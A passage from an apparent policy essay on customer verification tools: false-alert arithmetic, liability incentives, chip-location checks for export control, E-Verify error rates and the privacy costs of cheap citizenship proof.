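Better verification tools would help mainly by reducing false alerts. In the running example, a firm has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are wrongdoers. Its check catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of honest customers, or 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are right. A better tool that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest customers would flag about 100 of them. If it still caught 90 wrongdoers, nearly half of its alerts would be right.

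A better tool could reverse a result from the liability model. Under a knowledge standard, the firm did better by not checking, because checking would save it about $1.8 million in expected penalties but lose it $2.5 million in margin on the customers it refused. With the better tool, it would lose only about $50,000 on honest customers and $45,000 on the wrongdoers it turned away. Checking would then leave it about $1.7 million better off, so it would pay up to $17 per customer for the tool without any new law.

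But the honest people who are still flagged might get less attention. When 98% of alerts were false, the firm would pay up to $490 to review each one, because nearly every review saved the firm's margin on an honest customer. When 53% are false, it would pay only about $260, even though the review is worth about $1,300 to the firm and its customers together. The number of people harmed drops from thousands to about 100, but each is more likely to be refused without a review. A regulator that welcomes better tools should therefore also require firms to review each refusal.

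The improvement depends on how common wrongdoing is. If only ten of the 100,000 customers were wrongdoers, the better tool would catch nine and still flag 100 honest people, so about 8% of its alerts would be right. Wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest customers is also an ambitious target. E-Verify wrongly flagged about 0.3% of authorized workers, even after years of corrections to government records, and missed about half of the unauthorized ones. With E-Verify's error rates and the original number of wrongdoers, the firm would catch 46 of them and flag about 300 honest customers, so roughly 13% of its alerts would be right. That would still be a large improvement on 2%, but the firm would miss more wrongdoers than it does now.

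### What firms would have to know

None of these tools measures a customer's intentions. Ines Moreau and the thief who stole her hospital's code could both hold genuine credentials, use computers in permitted countries and run attested software. A tool could verify that Moreau works for the hospital, which is good evidence about her purpose, but employees sometimes misuse their access.

Better evidence also increases a firm's legal obligations. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the companies that build its servers are not responsible for what happens after distributors resell the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. But sellers must follow up warning signs, and location checks on chips would add new ones, such as a chip that stops responding or responds from too far away. Once these checks are routine, a seller that ignores the warning signs will find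 it hard to plead ignorance, and so might a seller that chose not to install the checks.

In the category where five customers in a thousand are wrongdoers, the expected penalty was $100 per customer when prosecutors could prove knowledge in one case out of ten. If the tool's records raised that to nine in ten, a firm that ignored its alerts would face $900, more than its $500 margin. A firm that acted on alerts and caught 90% of the wrongdoers would face at most $100, even under strict liability. The higher penalty would fall on firms that collect evidence and do nothing with it, as TD Bank did with its auditors' warnings. But a small firm that can't afford to follow up every alert could leave the market for fear of the penalty, so regulators should specify which signals require action and how quickly.

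The same records can serve purposes that were not stated when the system started. A network built to find smuggled chips could show a government where a rival's computing power is, and a shared database of bank payments could be searched for political donors or people without legal status. Privacy-preserving designs limit this by not collecting the information, which is more dependable than promising not to use it.

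Verification technology would not limit how often firms ask for proof of citizenship. Firms now check citizenship by collecting and storing passports, and the expense deters many that have no need to know. If customers could prove citizenship with one tap, a bank, a landlord or an AI company could require proof from everyone at almost no cost. People who couldn't produce it, because of an expired document, an old phone or a mistake in a government record, would then be turned away from many more places.
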